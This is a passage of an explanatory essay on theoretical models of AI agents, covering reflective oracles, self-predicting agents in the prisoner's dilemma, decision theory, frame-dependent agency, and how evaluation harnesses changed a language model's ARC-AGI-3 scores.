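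Leike and colleagues build a learner's hypotheses from this device. The learner considers every environment that a program can compute with the help of one reflective oracle, which includes all the ordinary computable environments. The learner's best policy can also be computed with the oracle. Suppose it has two actions, whose expected rewards V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

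½ + ½ [V(α) − V(β)]

If α is worth 0.8 and β is worth 0.6, this is 0.6, so the oracle must answer that it is above 0.5, and the learner picks α. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the learner does equally well either way.

The learner's policy requires only the oracle, so the hypotheses of such learners include environments that contain other such learners. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that a Bayesian agent with a prior over this class of environments has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

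No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that one can be limit-computable. This means a program's successive estimates settle on the right answers, as they do for Solomonoff's predictions. The program keeps provisional answers to the first k questions and checks them by running each program mentioned in the questions for k steps. It then adds another question and makes all the answers a little more precise. If there is no consistent way to continue, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It returns to any given stage only finitely often, so the answers converge.

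*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the limit-computable construction from two symbols to any finite number, so players can have more than two actions. It also gives a full proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, which the earlier work had only asserted.

### What the players learn

If Bayesian players with these hypotheses know the rules of a repeated game, their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round end up showing each side about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian always has a best policy without randomness. One exists here too, but the oracle may be unable to compute it.

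In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a reason to think that this kind of convergence is nearly impossible. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same, and if a tiny random amount is added to each payoff, the probability of that is zero. If neither player randomises, either they fail to predict each other or one of them fails to exploit a correct prediction. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their set of hypotheses is countable, so payoffs can't change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides exactly equal in value. The answer is valid, but the result then depends on a very delicate balance that the oracle has to supply.

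Players who don't know the rules may never reach an equilibrium, even when their priors contain a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the player who wins when the coins match keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but both have dogmatic priors, like the newcomer who never left tram 4, so neither tries anything else.

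Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is within any chosen distance of its best reply tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the players don't know the rules, each other's goals or that other players exist. The result therefore answers Weinbaum and Veitas's objection that a learner would need to know the others' goals in advance. It doesn't cover goals that form during the interaction, because the game determines each player's rewards from the start.

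Thompson sampling explores more than a Bayesian agent would, so its guarantee, like that of BayesExp, is worth little after a disastrous experiment. The players also learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to a move nobody has made.

All the players must also share an oracle. Suppose two friends have lost each other in a city with two stations, and each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to go to the northern one, and follows the answer. It is consistent for both to go north, both to go south, or both to choose by coin toss. A shared oracle picks one of these outcomes, but separate oracles might send the friends to different stations. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture, who might both know that people in their city meet at the northern station.

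### Agents that predict their own choices

Wyeth and colleagues' players treat their own actions as free choices that carry no information about anybody else. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues don't. When such an agent takes an action a, it updates the weight of each universe λ (lambda), since a universe predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts:

w(λ | history, a) = w(λ | history) · λ(a | history) / ρ(a | history)

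Here ρ is the average of all the universes' predictions, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each universe. Universes that gave the action a high probability gain weight, and so do their other predictions.

Suppose such an agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. It gives a weight of 1/4 to a universe in which the other player is its twin and both cooperate, and 1/4 to one in which they are twins and both defect. The remaining 1/2 goes to a universe in which the other player is a stranger and each of them cooperates with probability one half, independently. If the agent cooperates, it can rule out the universe in which both twins defect. The stranger universe gave its choice a probability of only one half, so its weight falls to 1/4 before rescaling, the same as that of the cooperating twins. The probability that the other player cooperates is therefore

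½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

By the same calculation, if the agent defects, the other player defects with probability 3/4. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent.

| The agent's choice | Payoff if the other does the same | Payoff if the other does the opposite | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3q |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q |

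Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q must be above 5/7 (about 71%). If q is 3/4, cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting is worth 2, so the agent cooperates. An agent like Self-AIXI, whose beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, would expect the other player to cooperate with probability 1/2 whatever it did. It would therefore expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

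Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to expect agents to resemble each other. The agents may share an origin, as AI systems built from the same base model do, or they may have found the same solution to the same problem. A preference for simple hypotheses also favours similarity, because a program that describes two copies of one agent can be much shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

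Even when an agent's choice is evidence about the other player's, the agent may still do better by defecting. If our agent gave the twin universes a total weight of 40% instead of 50%, q would be 0.7, so defecting would be worth 2.2 and cooperating only 2.1. The threshold for cooperation also depends on the payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues use 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which raises the threshold to 3/4 and would leave our original agent indifferent.

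An agent of this kind is part of its universe, so it needs a grain of truth about itself as well as about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues provide one by adapting reflective oracles, and also by introducing the reflective universal inductor, an idealised predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists.

The paper then defines two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with other agents' choices. An embedded equilibrium, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium, requires each policy to be the best one given how similar the agents actually are. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, exact twins can cooperate in an embedded equilibrium, but both defect in a Nash equilibrium. In repeated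 games, agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and under further conditions they approach an embedded equilibrium. These results are theorems about idealised agents, and the paper has no experiments section.

The subjective kind can depend on a false belief. Suppose an agent always cooperates because it believes that the other player would defect whenever the agent defected. If the other player cooperates no matter what the agent does, every round is consistent with the agent's belief. The agent could discover its mistake only by defecting, which it never does, so it keeps getting 3 points per round.

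### Is a choice evidence?

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would most want to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best consequences, and treats the choice as an intervention that does not affect the other player's behaviour. Philosophers disagree about which is right, and the prisoner's dilemma against a twin is one of their standard cases.

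The causal argument for defecting is that the agent can't influence its twin's choice. If the twin cooperates with probability c whatever the agent does, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c. Defecting is better by 1 + c for every value of c. Defenders of evidential reasoning point out that twins who follow this argument get 1 each, while twins who cooperate get 3 each. A causal theorist can answer that each cooperating twin would have got 5 by defecting alone. They disagree about whether that outcome counts as available to an agent that knows its twin will make the same choice.

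The evidential rule looks worse in other cases. Suppose people often take taxis because they are ill, and taxis make nobody ill. If a newcomer hailed a taxi, that would be evidence that she was ill, but walking instead wouldn't make her any healthier. An evidential theorist can reply that she already knows how she feels, and that given this knowledge, her choice gives her no further evidence of illness. This reply works only if she has noticed her symptoms.

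Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential rule, partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also argue that it suits present AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows which choice is rational. They acknowledge that an agent could instead follow a causal rule, still considering whole universes but not counting its own actions as evidence. In our example, this agent would expect cooperation with probability one half whatever it chose, and would defect, so self-prediction alone doesn't lead to cooperation.

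### What stays fixed

Reflective oracles leave the observer-independence assumption intact. Wyeth and colleagues show that each player's environment depends on the game and the other players' policies, but not on the player's own policy.

A universe is by definition an agent together with an environment, so changing the agent changes the universe. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the true universe depends on the agent's prior and on how it plans, whereas the true environment in the standard formalism doesn't. They add that their agents behave as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Both points seem to make the assumption of an observer-independent environment harder to defend, but the environment can stay the same when the agent changes.

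An environment that contains a copy of the agent changes whenever the agent does. Suppose an evaluator compares a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma with one that defects. If she tests both against the same opponent, the defector does better, earning 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. If she tests each program against a copy of itself, the cooperator earns 3 and the defector 1. V(π, μ) measures how well agent π does in a fixed environment μ, so it can express the first comparison but not the second, in which μ changes with π. The second comparison needs an extended environment, like Tempting Button.

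The relevant comparison depends on which agents the program will meet. A company that replaces one model with another may replace thousands of copies at once. If those copies mostly interact with one another, a test against a fixed opponent will be misleading. The law of such an environment depends on the agent but not on who describes the environment, since anyone who inspects the code can tell whether the opponent is a copy.

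## Who decides where the agent ends

Whether two agents are copies of each other depends on what we count as part of an agent. Two thermostats that run the same program with different sensors are copies if the agent is only the program, but not if it includes the sensor. Legg and Hutter's definition takes the boundary between an agent and its environment as given, and Weinbaum and Veitas asked how that boundary forms over time. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the evaluator has to choose the boundary, along with the other standards for deciding whether a system is an agent.

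### Four questions about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues use "agency" for a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They adopt a 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues, in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. To check these conditions, an evaluator needs a set of four commitments, one for each condition, which Abel and colleagues call a reference frame.

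"The thermostat" could mean the box on the wall, the box without its sensor, or the whole heating system, including the boiler. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We may count the stick as part of the person or as a separate object, depending on what the person is doing with it.

Suppose the heating comes on while everyone is asleep. If our causal model of the house has variables for the room's temperature and the thermostat's switch, we can say that the thermostat turned the heating on, but if the model has only the dial and the boiler, we attribute the action to whoever set the dial. Abel and colleagues take this point from Kenton and colleagues, whose method for finding agents in a causal model gives different answers for different choices of variables.

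Behaviour alone is compatible with any goal, so we can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat whose output is always "20°" has the goal of setting the room to 20°. The evaluator therefore needs a principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. The evaluator must also decide whether adaptation means any change of output or only a change of rule. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19° and off above 21° adapts only in the first sense, because its output changes with the temperature but its rule stays the same.

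These examples don't support Abel and colleagues' stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The last one mainly shows that "adapt" has two meanings, and the disagreement disappears once we say which we mean. Choosing a boundary is partly choosing which system to ask about, and Abel and colleagues grant that some readers will see this choice as different in kind from the other commitments. They describe their argument as "purely philosophical" and offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency, and therefore what their claim implies for intelligence.

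Legg and Hutter's definition needs a boundary between the agent and its environment, because without one there is no policy to score. With a boundary, the definition would score even a rock, whose policy is to do nothing.

### What changes with the boundary

Abel and colleagues can draw on a mathematical treatment of the boundary by Jiang (2019). *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* considers a program that learns to play a video game. One step shrinks the picture on the screen, and a neural network uses the smaller picture to choose an action. We can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player, and Abel and colleagues add that we could count only the network's last few layers as the player. At the other extreme, we can draw the line at the simulator's memory, so that the agent's input includes the state of the random-number generator, a fixed calculation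 whose results only look random. Moving the line can change which policy is best, even though it doesn't change anything the program does.

Suppose a computer runs the Two Coins Game and uses such a generator to toss the coins. If the agent's input is the screen, the best policy is still to guess one head every time. If its input is the computer's memory, the best policy is to calculate the next toss, which wins every round. A player who looks only at the screen and always guesses one head wins half of the rounds under either definition of the input. Her play is optimal if the input is defined as the screen, but it earns only half of the available reward if the input is defined as the memory.

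The Bellman error also changes. This is the gap between an action's estimated value and what the action brings on average, counting both the immediate reward and the estimated value of what follows. The rounds of the coin game don't affect each other, so only the immediate reward matters. Suppose the player estimates that guessing one is worth 0.5. She is exactly right if the input is the screen. If it is the memory, guessing one is certain to earn 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest, so her estimate is wrong by 0.5 every time. In an example from Jiang with the same numbers, the learner does exactly the same thing under both descriptions, but a standard theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.5 under one and at least −0.5 under the other. The second guarantee is empty because rewards in the example can't be negative.

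More ordinary data does not necessarily help the learner find out which description fits. Jiang proves that if there are enough possible situations, no algorithm can do noticeably better than chance at telling whether rewards are random or determined by details it has seen only once. An experimenter who can reset the simulator to exactly the same state can tell by checking whether the same reward follows.

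The boundary also matters when one agent learns from another. An expert who reads the memory guesses no heads, one head and two heads in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. If our player copies the expert by guessing in those proportions, she wins only 3/8 of the rounds, fewer than she won before. Jiang shows that in other games such an expert's demonstrations can be useless.

The expected total reward of a given policy, which we can estimate by running the program many times and averaging, doesn't depend on the boundary. Legg and Hutter's V(π, μ) is a total of this kind, so the boundary doesn't change the agent's value in a single environment. But their overall score, Υ, combines the agent's values across many environments. The boundary can change that score because it determines what moves with the agent from one environment to the next. Suppose a thermostat controls a powerful boiler in one house.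 The temperature there is the same whether or not we count the boiler as part of the agent. Now suppose we test the agent on a cold night in ten houses, four of which have boilers that are too weak. If the agent is only the thermostat, it keeps six houses warm. If it includes the powerful boiler, it keeps all ten warm.

### One model with two harnesses

Anyone who tests a language model faces the same choice, because a model can't play a game without software around it, called a harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the games of *ARC-AGI-3*, which come without instructions. The Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

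| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every setting. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. On the runs that succeeded with both harnesses, the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used roughly half as many tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

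OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. Many reports compared this with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that these are different tests, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) makes the case for counting the harness as part of the agent. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work this way and uses the same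 settings in its products. A comparison with people supports this argument, since someone trying an unfamiliar game remembers what she was thinking one move ago, and her memory isn't considered outside help.

ARC Prize had a good reason to keep harnesses simple. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In a test with Duke University, a hand-made harness brought Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a known game, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. In July, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reports.

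People designed the Duke harness for a particular game, so they deserve most of the credit for its success there. OpenAI's memory features, by contrast, contain nothing specific to any game, and the model also uses them on other tasks. If we want to know what OpenAI's product can do, the memory features count as part of the agent. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from several companies under the same conditions, although it may disadvantage a model trained to rely on its retained reasoning. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately because the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

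It is harder to decide where the agent ends if the model builds part of the harness. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then one to handle combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But Astra wrote those programs itself during the game. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions. Defining the agent as the model alone may work at the first move but leave out most of what it has learned by the last.

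### Intelligence as a property of agents in contexts

If a score always belongs to a model and its harness together, perhaps intelligence does too. Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend this view in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that an agent has this disposition only together with its context, which can include tools, other agents and physical surroundings.

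They compare an agent to one part of a circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb when connected, but none of them can do so alone. They then describe three men with Alzheimer's disease who are trying to find their way:

- Otto wanders through Manhattan without any aid. The regular grid of streets eventually brings him to his museum.
- Notto has a notebook with directions and gets there much faster.
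- Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where nothing guides him, and can't find his car.

Barack and Jaegle conclude that the grid and the notebook are part of the system that navigates. They test a proposed system by asking whether it would do the task under the relevant conditions. If the system itself prevents success, either it lacks the disposition to do the task or we have left out part of the system. They think every agent considered alone fails this test, because it can't perform tasks without the right context.

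The argument doesn't treat all conditions alike. The circuit can't light a bulb without a bulb, yet Barack and Jaegle count the bulb as something the circuit acts on, not as part of it. We could equally say that Otto is disposed to find his way when he is in Manhattan, without counting Manhattan as part of him. Barack and Jaegle discuss the related objection that a plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant.

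Barack and Jaegle count a condition as external if the agent needs it for all types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis or do mathematics, so oxygen isn't part of the intelligent system. The rule gives odd results. If Notto started using his notebook for tennis and mathematics as well, the notebook would stop being part of the system. The rule would also include the hand-made harness from the Duke test, which helps with one game, but exclude general memory features, which help with nearly everything. They say that their conditions fit a range of central cases and don't settle every case.

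They infer that intelligence is relative to a context and a task, and that no single scale can rank all agents. They describe a prehistoric toolmaker, Fred, who spent years mastering stone axes, and George, who makes far better tools in the year 3000 by pressing buttons. Fred would fail George's school tests, and George couldn't do most of what Fred's life required. Raising both in George's world wouldn't settle who is more intelligent, because Fred's patience with a long apprenticeship might help him less there.

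Barack and Jaegle still allow comparisons when the context and measure are fixed. They read Legg and Hutter's definition as setting one particular task, scoring well on one weighted collection of environments. Legg and Hutter could accept nearly all of this, since V(π, μ) already depends on both the agent and the environment, and the average depends on the evaluator's reference machine. The two sides mostly disagree about whether such an average should be called "general".

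The claim that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible needs more support. Barack and Jaegle consider a machine that surpasses the smartest human at everything people do today, and reply that by the time it exists, people's circumstances will have changed too. This is a reason to give people and the machine the same tools before comparing them, but not a reason to think the machine could never win.

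### Relative but measurable

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. If a woman walks forward at 1 metre per second through a tram moving at 10, her velocity is 1 relative to the tram and 11 relative to the street. Two people measuring from the street will agree on 11, and either can subtract the tram's speed to get her velocity relative to the tram.

Two laboratories that use the same games, harness and settings should get similar scores, but no known rule converts a score with the Standard harness into a score with the Provider Adapter. Switching from the first to the second raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort, and from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort. It also changed which effort setting did better. With the Standard harness, Astra scored far higher with no reasoning than with low effort, while with the Provider Adapter it scored slightly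 lower. (ARC Prize uses single runs, so the small difference may be chance.) Anyone who reports a score therefore has to name the harness.

Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it is useful to treat some systems as if they had beliefs and desires. But Abel and colleagues say it is still unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

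This criterion separates the working thermostat from the broken one. Suppose somebody opens a window in January. If we assume that the working thermostat aims at 20°, we can predict, without knowing anything about the wiring, that the heating will come on and then go off some time after the window is shut. If we assume the same goal for the broken thermostat, we can predict nothing beyond what we already knew, which is that its output never changes.

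Prediction can also guide the choice of boundary, and the best boundary depends on what somebody wants to predict. A tenant who wants to know whether a flat will be warm should include the boiler, while a manufacturer that sells only the box should leave it out. Two people who want to predict the same thing can check which boundary predicts it better. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a company that will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, and the Standard score is more relevant to one whose own software will keep only the model's notes.
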